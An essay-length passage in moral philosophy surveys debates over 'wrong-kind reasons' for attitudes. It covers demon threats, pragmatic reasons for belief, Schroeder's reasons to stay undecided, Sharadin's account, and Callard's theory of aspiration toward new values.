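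In *Kinds of Practical Reasons* (2006), Piller also argues that attitude-related reasons explain some ordinary cases just as well as the philosopher Joseph Raz's account does. Raz held that certain reasons work by excluding others from consideration. Suppose a father promises to choose his son's school without regard to the fees. Raz would say that the promise excludes the fees, although it doesn't lower them or show that something else matters more. On Piller's account, the promise might be a reason against preferring a school because it is cheap. That reason concerns what should move the father, not the merits of the schools.

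*Reasons as Reasons for Preferences* (2022) proposes more generally that every reason for an action or attitude consists in a reason for a preference. On this view, a reason to admire someone is a reason to prefer admiring him to not admiring him. The demon's threat is plainly a reason for that preference, so it seems to be a reason to admire him. One could avoid this result by adding the condition that a person must be able to admire him for that reason. Much of the dispute is about whether to add this condition.

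### The belief that saves the world

In *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief*, Andrew Reisner (2008) argues that benefits can be reasons even for belief, where the case for them looks weakest. He imagines that a rich eccentric will give Joe half his fortune if, next Tuesday, Joe believes that it is Wednesday. The usual response is that Joe has no reason to believe this, only a reason to cause himself to believe it. Reisner compares him with Jill, who has a ticket for a concert that admits no latecomers. She has a reason to arrive on time and, because of that, a reason to leave home early. She would get in even if a friend threw her into a car and carried her to the door, just as the eccentric will pay however Joe comes by the belief. Reisner infers that Joe has a reason to have the belief and, because of that, a reason to cause it. He admits that belief may differ from action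 in some relevant way, but he thinks his opponents must show how.

A reason to make yourself hold a belief is no use to you when you already hold it. For example, a millionaire might offer you riches for believing that there is a lamp in your office when you already believe there is one.

In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), Reisner concedes that the two sides have reached something of a stalemate over the simple threat, in which a demon will destroy the world unless you believe something that your evidence opposes. He therefore adds that the demon will also destroy the world if you do anything to make yourself believe it, or even want to believe it. In this version, you already hold the belief, did nothing to cause it and do not want to have it, so you have saved the world. Yet if benefits are never reasons for belief, you have not conformed to any of your reasons for belief, action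 or desire. Reisner finds it hard to see how anyone not already committed to the theory could accept this.

Richard Chappell had answered an earlier version in a blog post, *Who has intuitions about whether there are state-given reasons?* (2009). He grants that the demon's extra conditions defeat the proposal that you have a reason only to cause the belief. But he thinks you still have a reason to want it. The belief would save the world, so it is desirable that you hold it, and the demon can't change that by punishing people who desire it. The demon can only make it desirable that you not have this desire. This is strange, because a person who formed the fitting desire would prevent what she desired. Chappell explains that it is better to be irrational when a demon punishes people for being rational.

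In the comments, Reisner said that this point had made him rethink his objection, and he revised it. Suppose you have reasons to want the belief, but the bad effects of wanting it are never reasons against wanting it. Then you have most reason to want the belief even if wanting it will end the world. Reisner also argued that calling the belief desirable is not enough, because facts about what is good do not by themselves settle how a person should be, as "ought" is supposed to do.

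Those who deny that benefits are reasons for attitudes must therefore accept that a person could believe, want and do everything she had reason to, and the world would end because of it. Chappell accepts this. Reisner must accept that a person may have decisive reason for an irrational belief that she couldn't form on the basis of that reason. He does, because he thinks that being rational is different from being as one ought to be. Chappell suspects that their remaining disagreement is about the word "reason". Both agree that it would be best if she held the belief, and that holding it would be irrational.

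Reisner's appeal to guidance seems to me the weak point of his reply, because the reason he defends could not guide anyone in this case. If someone tried to follow it, the demon would destroy the world. His argument does succeed against the claim that benefits are only ever reasons to bring about an attitude, but it doesn't refute Chappell.

In a version of the same case about admiration, the demon spares the world only if somebody already admires him and has never tried or wanted to. Philosophers might disagree over whether his one sincere admirer has a reason to admire him, but the fact that her admiration saves the world does not make him admirable.

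### How benefits and evidence might combine

Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, defends the view that benefits can be reasons for belief. The paper argues that recent arguments that only evidence can be a reason for belief set too demanding a test for being a reason. The same test would rule out practical reasons for action, which both sides accept. For example, a concert hall's rule gives Jill a reason to arrive on time, but finding the rule convincing doesn't put her in her seat, since she still has to leave the house and catch a train. If a reason had to produce its result directly, she would have no reason to arrive on time. Hieronymi could answer that believing consists in settling a question, while arriving somewhere does not.

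Berker's *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (2018) argues in the opposite direction, from differences between norms for action and norms for belief. If two restaurants are equally good, you may go to either, but if the evidence for and against the butler's guilt is equally strong, you should suspend judgement. If someone then offered you a small bribe to believe he is guilty, and bribes and evidence simply added up, as reasons for choosing a restaurant do, you ought to believe it. That seems wrong, so anyone who counts both as reasons for belief has to explain how they combine.

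Reisner has a case in which suspending judgement is not an option. A machine scans your brain for a belief about which number its screen will show next. If you expect a positive number *n*, it will show ½*n* + 1. If you expect zero or a negative number, it will show ½*n* − 1. If you expect no particular number, it will show 16. You know all this. Expecting 28 produces 15, so that belief would be false. The beliefs that come true are those for which the number shown equals the number expected:

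*n* = ½*n* + 1, which gives *n* = 2, and *n* = ½*n* − 1, which gives *n* = −2.

You can't sensibly suspend judgement, because you know that this would make the machine show 16, and as soon as you expected 16 it would show 9. Before you settle on a belief, no evidence favours 2 over −2. Suppose someone offers a prize for expecting −2. Reisner sees no good objection to counting the prize as a reason, since the belief it favours will be true.

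This supports only the modest claim that benefits can decide between beliefs when considerations of truth leave the choice open. But choices about what to value may be like this more often than they are like the case of the demon and the mud, because far more things are worth valuing than anyone has time to value. If opera and chess both deserve devotion and all your friends play chess, their company seems a fair reason to become devoted to chess. Reisner does not extend the argument to values, and the extension works only if both pursuits are worth valuing.

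In *Welfarist Pluralism*, Reisner (2024) proposes that facts about a person's wellbeing ultimately determine what she ought to believe. He counts being in a good epistemic state, for example by believing what is true or what the evidence supports, as a basic part of wellbeing. Evidence therefore gives her reasons that do not depend on whether a true belief makes her happier or more successful. He contrasts his view with the philosopher Stephanie Leary's, on which evidence-based and benefit-based reasons have separate foundations, and with the view that evidence matters only for its further benefits.

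| View | Why is evidence a reason to believe? | Why is pleasure a reason to believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate foundations | That is simply the nature of evidence | Pleasure gives reasons in its own right |
| Reisner's view | Being in a good epistemic state is part of wellbeing | Pleasure is another part of wellbeing |
| Further benefits only | Following evidence tends to bring pleasure, success and so on | Pleasure is one of those benefits |

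Reisner objects to the last view because a belief about the distant past can please us just as much when it only seems true. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would make almost no difference whether such a belief was true. Logins (2022), in *Overcoming the Evidentialism–Pragmatism Dispute*, uses terms from Barry Maguire and Jack Woods to describe a more radical position, on which only practical considerations can be authoritative reasons to believe. Evidence might then determine which beliefs are correct, as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but people would need a practical reason to care about correctness.

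Reisner's account partly answers Berker by giving evidence and benefits a common measure. When the evidence about the butler is balanced, suspending judgement may be the better epistemic state, and so better for you. Only a large bribe to believe he is guilty would make up for losing that state. People who think no sum could make it right to believe he is guilty will still reject the account.

### The paradox of hedonism

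Real life also supplies cases in which it pays to value something for its own sake, such as that of the hedonist who does better by caring about knowledge. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen trace this "paradox of hedonism" to the eighteenth-century sermons of Joseph Butler. Someone who takes up astronomy purely for enjoyment will probably stay in on cold nights. Someone who wants to know what is out there will stand in the cold for hours and be thrilled when a faint galaxy finally appears. A hedonist can put the lesson as an argument:

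1. Only pleasure is good for its own sake.
2. People who also care about knowledge for its own sake get more pleasure than people who care only about pleasure.
3. If an attitude has good effects, that is a reason to have it.
4. So there is a reason to value knowledge for its own sake, although it is not good for its own sake.

Parfit would reject the third step and say that the hedonist has reason only to want to value knowledge and to cultivate the habit. A hedonist who follows this advice would then end up loving knowledge without, on his own view, having any reason to love it. On Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's view, he does have a reason to love it. They can use the example without believing in hedonism, since they need only say that a definition of value shouldn't rule it out in advance.

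The hedonist's situation also resembles a mild version of Reisner's case. If he keeps checking whether his love of knowledge is bringing him pleasure, it will probably bring him less. He does best if he loves knowledge and stops thinking about why he wanted to love it.

The benefit of valuing something can lie in the valuing itself, not only in its effects. Some philosophers hold that only states of mind are good in themselves. They could say that cherishing a landscape is good in itself, though the landscape is not, and that this gives us a reason to cherish it even if doing so has no effects.

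Friendship may be another example. Reisner discusses Sarah Stroud's argument that part of being someone's friend is discounting evidence that they are disloyal or unkind. If she is right, our reasons to be friends are also reasons to hold some beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. Chappell replies that a good friend may notice a person's virtues more readily than their faults, and that this is fitting even if the biased beliefs it produces are not. This seems a plausible description of many friendships, but it doesn't help with the hedonist, who benefits from caring about knowledge rather than from noticing some things more readily than others.

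It is less clear that the hedonist can value knowledge while believing that it has no worth of its own. Kubala's example of Rafael, who cares about football but thinks it a waste of time, suggests that he can. But if Scheffler is right that valuing something includes believing that it is good, the hedonist can value knowledge for its own sake only by giving up hedonism or holding conflicting beliefs. If hedonism were true and benefits were also reasons for belief, he would have a reason to stop believing a true theory of value, because he would enjoy life more if he did.

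### Justified without having learned

On this view, a person can be fully justified in adopting a value without learning anything by doing so. If hedonism is true and a hedonist comes to love knowledge for its own sake, he may have the attitude that he has most reason to have, but he hasn't learned what makes knowledge worth valuing for its own sake, because nothing makes it worth valuing in that way. Conversely, a recovering gambler might come to appreciate the real elegance of poker and still have overwhelming reason not to care about it.

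Saying that someone adopted a value for the wrong kind of reason does not imply that she was irrational. Heuer points out that within the fitting-attitude theory, wrong-kind reasons are just apparent counterexamples to a definition. A value adopted for its benefits may still be irrational on other grounds, such as a conflict with the person's beliefs.

Even if the paid judge had a genuine reason to value mercy, one can object that judges shouldn't take money to change how they sentence. That objection concerns bribery rather than her reason for valuing mercy. It would apply equally if she had learned the worth of mercy in the prisons and then accepted the donor's money for valuing it. If the donor had paid her to value gardening instead, there would be largely nothing to object to on these grounds.

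Another complaint is that her new value will affect the sentences she passes. The donor pays her for valuing mercy, not for any particular sentence, so the payment is no reason to take three years off a burglar's sentence, just as Kavka's million is no reason to drink the toxin. If mercy in a judge is really weakness, her new value will lead her to pass bad sentences that harm other people. Anyone who counts the benefits of an attitude as reasons for it should count its harms as reasons against it. Her reason to value mercy may therefore be genuine but far outweighed by the reasons against it.

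Reisner's account of wellbeing, if extended from belief to valuing, suggests another complaint about the drug. Appreciating what is worthwhile may be part of living well. If so, the drug made the judge care about mercy without giving her the understanding that would have been good for her. On that account, though, enough money could make up for the missing understanding.

The contented judge is much less open to criticism. Nobody bribed her, and she used ordinary means that she could have abandoned at any time. Her happiness was a real reason to value mercy, though she too must weigh it against the effects of her sentences on other people. If mercy is one of many things worth valuing, she resembles the person who takes up chess for the company. But it would be a mistake for her to offer her happiness as evidence that mercy is worthwhile. Unless she also came to appreciate mercy along the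 way, a colleague who watched her change would not yet have learned anything about how judges should sentence, only something about what makes them happy.

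## The view that the line between the two kinds of reason lies elsewhere

Philosophers need a way to tell the demon's threat apart from reasons such as courage or kindness, whether or not they count the threat as a reason to admire him. Those who count benefits as reasons for an attitude must say which reasons are of the wrong kind. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that philosophers who count benefits only as reasons to want the attitude must still say what makes something a reason for wanting an attitude and not for having it. Parfit's distinction offers both sides a simple test, asking whether the reason comes from a fact about the object or from a fact about having the attitude. Many philosophers accept that there are two kinds of reason but think this test draws the line in the wrong place.

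### Restating a benefit as a fact about the object

Preferring Crisp's saucer of mud would save you from pain, which is a fact about the preference. It follows that the saucer is such that preferring it would save you from pain, which is a fact about the saucer. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that this inference is always possible. If an attitude towards an object would have some property P, then the object has a matching property P′, that of being such that this attitude towards it would have P. The inference also works in reverse. If a woman is brave, your admiration for her has the property of being directed at someone brave. Every state-given reason therefore has a matching object-given reason, so the test cannot separate wrong-kind reasons from right-kind ones.

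One might object that the saucer's new property is not a real one. Philosophers call such features "Cambridge properties", and an example is a house's property of standing five kilometres north of an admirable person. Sydney Shoemaker proposed that real properties have causal powers, which the saucer's new property lacks. But when a demon wants people to admire him, his readiness to punish them is a real feature of him with real effects. Another proposal counts only an object's internal features, which do not depend on its relations to other things. This excludes the threat, but it also excludes some good reasons. A vase may deserve more appreciation for its own sake because it is rare, and people may treasure a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana.

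Philip Stratton-Lake defended Parfit's test by arguing that the two descriptions pick out a single reason, which nobody would naturally describe as a fact about the mud. Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, replied that an artificial description can still be true. If the mud has the property, a rule that admits reasons based on the object's properties will admit this one. Jonas Olson proposed a stricter rule, which excludes any reason that refers to attitudes, openly or covertly. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen objected that a person may be more admirable for not caring whether people admire her, or more lovable for returning love.

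Lang proposes asking whether the reason would survive if we gained nothing from having the attitude. Without the threat of punishment, we would have no reason to admire the demon, but we would still have a reason to admire the brave woman. The test also works for a reformed demon who compensates his victims and protects the innocent. His good works may benefit you, but not because you admire him, so the reason to admire him would survive. Lang also considers a demon who makes his threat in every possible situation, so that we can't ask what would happen without it. He concludes that the test then yields no result, and so does not imply that the demon is good.

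As Lang words it, however, the test rules out only reasons that depend on a benefit to the person who has the attitude. A parent's duty to cherish even an unworthy child would remain if the parent gained nothing by it, so it passes the test without showing any merit in the child. Lang also raises a doubt about all such rules. Philosophers know how each case should be classified before they have found a rule that fits it, so they seem to be using judgments about value to sort reasons, when the fitting-attitude account was supposed to use reasons to explain value.

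### Justifying an attitude and appearing in it

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen propose a repair in which a right-kind reason both justifies an attitude and appears within it as the feature for which the person favours the object. For example, a person's courage can justify admiring her, and it is also what you admire her for. Similarly, the fact that a wilderness is unspoiled can justify cherishing it, and you cherish it for being unspoiled.

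Benefits usually don't play the second role. Suppose that caring about a friend for his own sake makes you happier. A hedonist will count this as a reason to care about him, but you care about him for his kindness, his humour and the things you have been through together. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen require the second role because someone who admires a person should be able to move directly from admiring her to judging what is good about her. They can do this only if they already admire her for the relevant features.

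Not every attitude picks out features in this way. A man may love his wife without loving her *for* anything in particular. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if her charm gives him a reason to love her like this, it also gives him a reason to cherish her for her charm. For beliefs, the second role is instead to serve as a premise. When your cat comes in soaking wet, you can infer that it is raining, even though that belief is about the weather and not the cat. But you can't infer that a problem has a solution from the fact that believing so would make your life more bearable.

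The philosopher Folke Tersman came up with a counterexample to this proposal. A demon demands that you admire him for his own sake, and precisely for his determination to punish you if you don't. That determination both gives you a reason to admire him and is the feature you are to admire him for, yet it makes him worse.

Stephen Darwall doubted that anyone could obey this demon. He thought we can admire people for being threatening, but not because we will be harmed if we don't admire them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that masochistic admiration is not obviously impossible. They add that even a merely conceivable case would be a problem, because they are testing a definition of value.

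D'Arms suggested a further condition to deal with Tersman's demon. Many emotions have a characteristic concern: shame is about weakness, amusement about incongruity, and admiration about strength or achievement. Under D'Arms's condition, a right-kind reason must justify an emotion by way of that concern. If you admire the demon, you see his determination as a strength, but your interest in not being hurt is what justifies your admiration. This diagnosis seems correct.

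Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen have two reservations about D'Arms's account. First, "strength" and "weakness" may themselves be value terms, in which case the account explains one value by another. Second, desire does not seem to have a characteristic concern, since people can want things for almost any feature. A demon could still demand that you desire some state of affairs precisely because he will punish you if you don't. Valuing normally includes both emotions and preferences, so D'Arms's condition would cover only part of valuing. It could help us assess a judge's unease at a long prison sentence, but perhaps not her bare preference for shorter ones.

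### Proper reasons for staying undecided

All these repairs try to keep the benefits of an attitude from counting as right-kind reasons. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder argues that some of these benefits should count. He begins with the option of having no intention, which the demon and the toxin puzzle leave out. Tomorrow you will either drive to Los Angeles or not, but today you can intend to drive, intend not to drive, or intend neither.

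Suppose a trip along the coast is worthwhile only if your brother is in town. He probably isn't, so if you had to decide now, you would choose to stay at home. But he is going to ring this afternoon and tell you, and you don't need to decide before then, so it is sensible to wait. His call is a reason not to form an intention yet, though it is not a reason to go or to stay.

This reason has the marks of the right kind. One can easily wait because a call is coming, and the coming call makes it less rational to form an intention now. Schroeder compares it with an offer of a thousand dollars if, half an hour before giving a talk in Oxford, he still hasn't decided whether to wear clothes to it. He can't stay undecided just for the money. He might keep himself undecided by talking on the phone with nudist friends, but that is an indirect method, like those of Pascal's convert. Both the call and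 the money make it useful to be undecided, and neither bears on what to do. Parfit's test therefore can't separate them, although they differ in the same way as evidence and a bribe.

A more urgent matter can also be a proper reason to wait. If your smoke alarm goes off while you are choosing between two graduate schools, and you have weeks left to decide, you should see to the alarm, even though it has no bearing on which school is better.

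Schroeder finds the same pattern in belief. Suppose a doctor sends a sample from a suspicious spot on a patient's skin to a laboratory. The patient's earlier spots were all harmless, so this one probably is too, but it makes sense to wait for the result before concluding that it is. The fact that a result is coming is not evidence either way.

There can also be proper reasons to decide sooner. Suppose your wife needs to know, before your brother is due to ring, whether she can have the car. She can manage either way, but she has to plan her day. This gives you a reason to make up your mind now and, since your brother is probably away, to decide to stay at home. Here a benefit of having an intention is a right-kind reason for having it. Schroeder suspects that there is no parallel case for belief, because people can always act without having made up their minds about the facts.

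### Three objections to Schroeder

Someone could say that withholding an intention is a separate attitude with its own object, and that your brother's call is an object-given reason for it. Schroeder asks what that object could be. If it is the intention you are withholding, then an offer of money for lacking that intention seems to concern the object more directly than the call does. He also imagines that you never think about the trip, so you have no intention but aren't withholding one either. It would still be irrational to form the intention before the call, so the call counts against the intention itself.

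A second objection is that you first settle whether to make up your mind and then which way, and that the call matters only at the first stage. Schroeder doubts that we can separate the stages so neatly, because evenly balanced evidence is itself a reason not to make up your mind. Even if we can, the call and the money still differ at the first stage. Not making up your mind isn't an attitude with an object, so Parfit's test doesn't apply there.

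The objection Schroeder takes most seriously is that having no intention is the default and needs no reasons. On this view, the coming call only raises the standard that reasons for an intention must meet. He replies that an offer of money doesn't raise the standard, so the objector still has to distinguish the right kind of reason for raising it from the wrong kind. The objector must also explain how people can hold off on forming an intention *because* a call is coming, just as they act on other reasons.

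These are good replies, but they depend on the marks Schroeder uses to recognise right-kind reasons. As Sharadin notes in *Reasons Wrong and Right* (2016), Hieronymi later argued that such marks are not always reliable. Her own account is among Schroeder's targets, since your brother's call does not bear on the question of whether to drive.

Schroeder suggests that the call and the money differ because of what intentions are for. An intention closes a question so that a person can plan around the answer. If you decide too early, you miss the chance to use your brother's news only because your intention closes the question, whereas you would lose the thousand dollars even if it didn't.

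Belief has the similar job of giving people something to rely on in their reasoning. This may explain why the stakes matter. Suppose it is Friday, you have a pay cheque to deposit, and the queue at the bank is long. If the deposit can wait, you may simply believe that the bank will be open on Saturday. If you will lose your house unless the money is in by Sunday, you have a reason to find out more before you believe it. Schroeder admits that it is controversial whether high stakes affect how rational a belief is. He also sees a difficulty for his suggestion. If someone paid you not to have an intention *that does its usual job*, the payment would depend on the job and would still be the wrong kind of reason. Schroeder argues that a theory of what ultimately separates the two kinds of reason must link each attitude with its own kind of benefit or drawback. He takes his cases as some evidence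 that a theory of this form can succeed, but does not claim to have one.

### What the rival accounts say about the demon

Schroeder had earlier proposed a more definite account, which Sharadin describes and criticises. On that account, the right-kind reasons for an attitude are those that everyone who has the attitude shares, simply because they have it. The demon's threat doesn't qualify, because even if he threatened everybody, their reason to admire him would come from the threat and not from their admiring him. The account also covers activities such as chess, where the fact that castling will lead to checkmate is a right-kind reason to castle, but an offer of money is not.

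Sharadin doubts both that the shared reasons exist and that they match the right-kind reasons. Schroeder had suggested that admiration moves people to emulate those they admire, so everyone who admires people has a reason to admire only those worth emulating. But admiration doesn't always have this effect. You can admire someone's lifelong work to save the rainforests without being moved to do anything similar.

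Schroeder also suggested that admiration represents its object as being a certain way, and that everyone has a reason not to represent things falsely. This may explain why you shouldn't admire someone for generosity she lacks, but not why actual generosity is a reason to admire someone. If everyone also always had a reason to represent things truly, you would have a reason to learn every number in the phone book. In an earlier note, *Schroeder on the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem for Attitudes*, Sharadin says that to admire someone you may have to see her as a responsible agent. Being a human adult is evidence that she is one, but it is hardly a reason to admire her.

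Sharadin bases his account on imagining, an attitude that doesn't seem to have wrong-kind reasons. If a billionaire offers you a million dollars to imagine that your party will win an election, the money is an ordinary reason to imagine it, but it would be an odd reason to believe it. Sharadin explains the difference by comparing belief to a map of the London Underground, and imagining to a splash of paint that happens to look like one. An inaccurate map is a bad map, but a splash of paint can't be inaccurate. Similarly, a false belief is faulty as a belief, while imagining something false is not faulty as imagining. Admiration is faulty if its object is not admirable, and fear if its object is not dangerous. Sharadin proposes that a right-kind reason is evidence that an attitude meets the standard that comes with being that kind of attitude.

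This account handles every version of the demon, including Tersman's, because the demon's threat to punish people is not evidence that the demon is admirable. But to apply the account, we must already know what makes someone admirable. Sharadin accepts this consequence. People who thought chastity made a woman admirable took it to be a right-kind reason to admire her, and those who reject their view of chastity also reject the reason. Schroeder's cases are harder for the account to handle. A pending laboratory report is not evidence that the patient's belief would be false, yet it seems to be a right-kind reason not to form the belief.

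Other philosophers return to Brentano and Ewing and treat fittingness as basic. They can say that you have overwhelming reason to admire the demon, but that hatred and contempt fit him. On this view, right-kind reasons are those that make an attitude fitting. The demon was not a problem for theories that defined value by what is fitting, and became one when philosophers replaced "fitting" with "ought" or "reason". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that an editor of the journal that published their article called this replacement "philosophical bait and switch", and they concede that the charge is partly fair.

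Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen still object that the definition of value is circular if a fitting attitude is one that is adequate to the value of its object. If we can say nothing more about fittingness, they think we have explained value by something just as puzzling. Lang makes a similar complaint about Sven Danielsson and Jonas Olson, who distinguish reasons for holding an attitude from reasons for its correctness. Lang thinks "correctness" only names what they need to explain.

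| Account | Why the threat is not a right-kind reason to admire the demon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's distinction | It concerns the effects of admiring him | The effects can be restated as facts about him |
| Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen | It is not what you would admire him for | Tersman's demon demands to be admired for it |
| Schroeder's shared reasons | People do not have it simply because they admire someone | Shared reasons may not match right-kind reasons |
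| Sharadin | It is not evidence that he is admirable | We must already know what is admirable |
| Fittingness as basic | It does not make admiration fit him | Fittingness remains unexplained |

The last two accounts are the most reliable on the demon case, but both rely on a prior idea of what merits admiration, which limits their use in disputes about values. If one judge thinks mercy is a virtue and another thinks it is a weakness, they can't settle the matter by first agreeing on which reasons are of the right kind, because that depends on whether mercy is worth valuing.

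### One fact, two reasons

In *Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)*, Howard raises a difficulty for any rule that sorts facts into right-kind and wrong-kind reasons. Hieronymi had already observed that one consideration can bear on two questions. Howard shows that this causes trouble when we weigh reasons to find out whether an attitude is fitting. He imagines Ba'al-zebub, a lesser cousin of Crisp's demon, who threatens to disrupt Manhattan's traffic unless you fear him. The threat displays his power, which is a right-kind reason to fear him. It is also an incentive to fear him, and a very strong one if you will be deported unless you deliver some papers downtown today.

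If a reason is a fact, there is only one reason here, a very strong one of the right kind, so it would seem fitting to be very afraid of Ba'al-zebub. But great fear isn't fitting, because his powers don't extend far beyond traffic. Howard concludes that facts are not identical to reasons and suggests that they may instead constitute reasons, as clay constitutes a statue. The same threat could then give you a weak reason of the right kind and a strong reason of the wrong kind to fear him.

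A critic might try to avoid this by counting only more basic facts, such as how powerful the demon is, and ignoring the threat. Howard replies with another example. A friend knows that you are forgetful, so she makes you promise to believe that you have made a promise. The fact that you made this promise is both excellent evidence for the belief and a moral reason to have it, since you ought to keep your word. There is no more basic evidence to use instead.

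Howard does not discuss how people's values change, but mixed facts of this kind are probably more common in ordinary life than plain bribes. Suppose a judge hears that the colleagues she most respects have come to value mercy. If they have good judgment, this is some evidence that mercy is worth valuing. She also learns that valuing it would please them. Even if we knew that this news had changed her mind, we wouldn't know whether she had responded to the evidence or to the prospect of approval.

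### Postponing a value

None of these philosophers asks when a person should take on a new value, so applying their arguments to that question extends them beyond what they claimed. Suppose a judge finds the case for mercy attractive but is due to tour the prisons next month, and she decides not to commit herself until then. Staying undecided is useful because she will soon know more, although the planned tour is not itself evidence for or against mercy. If Schroeder's argument extends to values, the planned tour is a right-kind reason to wait.

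Now suppose a colleague of hers stays undecided because a promotion committee dislikes judges with firm views. The colleague's reason also concerns the usefulness of being undecided, but it is of the wrong kind. Both judges' reasons concern the attitude rather than its object, so that fact alone can't show that either judge is handling her values badly.

The extension depends on what valuing does. Someone who values mercy makes choices with it in mind and would feel a loss if she gave it up. If she takes up the value too early, she may find it hard to revise when she learns more. This problem comes from what valuing normally does, just as the problem with deciding too early comes from what intentions normally do. The comparison works better for her belief that mercy is good and her policy in sentencing than for her feelings, which she may not be able to put off until after the tour.

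A deadline can instead be a reason to settle the question. If the judge has to sentence someone on Monday, she needs a policy about mercy by then, much as your wife needs to know about the car. But the deadline is a reason to adopt a working policy, which she could follow without caring about mercy for its own sake.

Supporters of a long reflection want humanity to put off irreversible steps while it works out what is valuable. Schroeder's example of the bank suggests that high stakes might also be a proper reason to put off firm beliefs about value. If so, people who declined to adopt a new value during such a period would not be corrupt merely because their reason concerned timing. But they could easily misuse this reason. Your brother's call will come this afternoon and answer a definite question, whereas in ethics there is nearly always another argument to wait for. A judge who would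 lose a donor's support by valuing mercy could therefore keep waiting as long as the support lasted.

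## The view that a value taken up for its benefits can later be learned

People come to understand many things only by practising them, so a judge who refuses to value mercy until she fully understands it may never begin. People often start practising for an unrelated reason, as when a girl takes up the piano because her parents insist, or a student reads *Middlemarch* for an exam. Some of them end up loving music or novels, and nobody calls their love a sham because of how it began. People who adopt a value for money or happiness may likewise come to hold it sincerely, even if they started for a bad reason. Philosophers who disagree about whether benefits are reasons to value something can all accept this, since it concerns what happens to a person after she has begun.

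### Practice before understanding

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as they become lyre players by playing the lyre. Someone who isn't yet just can do these acts, he says, because she can do what a just person would do without doing it in the way a just person does. She may return a lost purse because her father is watching, whereas a just person returns it knowingly, for the sake of doing so, and from a settled character. Aristotle therefore allows a beginner to start with a poor reason and expects her to acquire a better one.

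Michael Good (2024), in *Moral Transformation in Theory, Practice, and Application*, describes the stages of becoming temperate. At the first stage, a woman at a work party where two glasses of champagne would be appropriate accepts a third, and it doesn't occur to her to refuse. At the second, she decides to refuse but takes the glass anyway. At the third, she refuses with effort, and at the last she refuses without having to think about it. Good argues that copying a temperate person's acts isn't enough to get her through these stages, because her old desires work against her, and that she also has to practise a temperate person's beliefs and desires.

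Repetition might change her desires without teaching her anything. Practice can also teach, as the classicist Myles Burnyeat explains in a passage that Wolfson (2024) quotes in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*. You can learn from a friend that skiing is enjoyable, but in a stronger sense you learn it only by skiing and coming to enjoy it. For Burnyeat, learning to enjoy something is not sharply distinct from learning that it is enjoyable. But practice doesn't always lead people to the truth. Aristotle says that people become bad builders by building badly, and practice can also lead a person to enjoy humiliating others.

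Pascal gives similar advice to readers who accept his wager but still can't believe in God. In the *Pensées* he tells them to copy people who were once in the same position and began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. He thinks the readers' passions are holding them back, not a lack of proofs. He promises that they will become honest, humble and grateful, and will finally recognise that they had bet on a certainty.

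Pascal evidently thinks that the convert will learn something, because practice removes the passions that kept him from seeing the truth. A sceptic will say that years of kneeling have merely worn down the convert's resistance. The sceptic can add that the same routine, followed in a mosque or a Hindu temple, would probably have produced a different conviction that felt just as secure. So the method's success doesn't show whether Pascal or the sceptic is right. To decide that, we would have to know what the convert now understands that he didn't before.

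### The student in the music class

Agnes Callard calls the work people do towards values they don't yet have "aspiration". In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she argues that aspirants act on a special kind of reason, which she calls "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates something still to come. An aspirant knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and wants to improve it.

Callard's main example concerns two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants one, but she would reject any shortcut that didn't help her to appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it yet. She promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end of a symphony, and she arranges to meet a friend at the concert hall so that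 she can't back out and see a film instead.

Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason for listening to the symphony, and that this reason has two faces. The near face consists of things that appeal to her now, such as the grade. The far face is the value of music, which she will fully grasp only later. Callard rejects simpler answers because they misdescribe Jane. If Jane said she was listening for the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she said she was listening because music is worth hearing for its own sake, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. Giving both answers would describe a music lover who has oddly signed up for a beginners' class. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard adds that a true aspirant is embarrassed that grades matter to her.

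In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard also describes the love of music that Jane is working towards. A person who loves music takes joy in it, hears the difference between two performances of a piece, and is disappointed to miss a concert. Pinching yourself to stay awake is a sign that you don't appreciate the music. It counts as a response to the value of music only because you do it so that you can eventually listen without pinching.

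### Ambition, self-cultivation and drugs

Callard calls a person ambitious if she pursues a large goal whose value she already grasps. A candidate who knows exactly why she wants to be president is ambitious, and winning would satisfy a desire she already has rather than give her a new one. Callard also distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, someone who cares about her health might join a gym hoping to come to like exercise. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) says that such a person becomes a more coherent version of who she was before.

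Her argument that aspiration is something different starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose you try to give yourself a new value. If it follows from values you already hold, you have only worked out what you were committed to all along. If it doesn't, it came to you by accident or through someone else's influence, so you didn't give it to yourself. It seems to follow that nobody can create a really new value in herself.

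Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard for the earlier one. Jane is trying to appreciate music as a listener she hasn't yet become would, and that listener's appreciation is the measure of how well she is doing now. She doesn't derive her love of music from her old values. This doesn't require the later self to cause anything in the past. A beginner's French accent has ordinary causes, but fluent speakers set the standard for it, and the beginner may one day become one of them.

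Callard doesn't discuss a drug like the one the paid judge took, but her account suggests how it differs from Jane's chocolate. Both are indirect means, but the chocolate keeps Jane in her seat to hear the music, while the drug makes the judge care about mercy without any exposure to its effects. Callard says an aspirant doesn't end up with a new value the way she might end up with an ulcer or an inheritance. The aspirant also relies less and less on other people's help.

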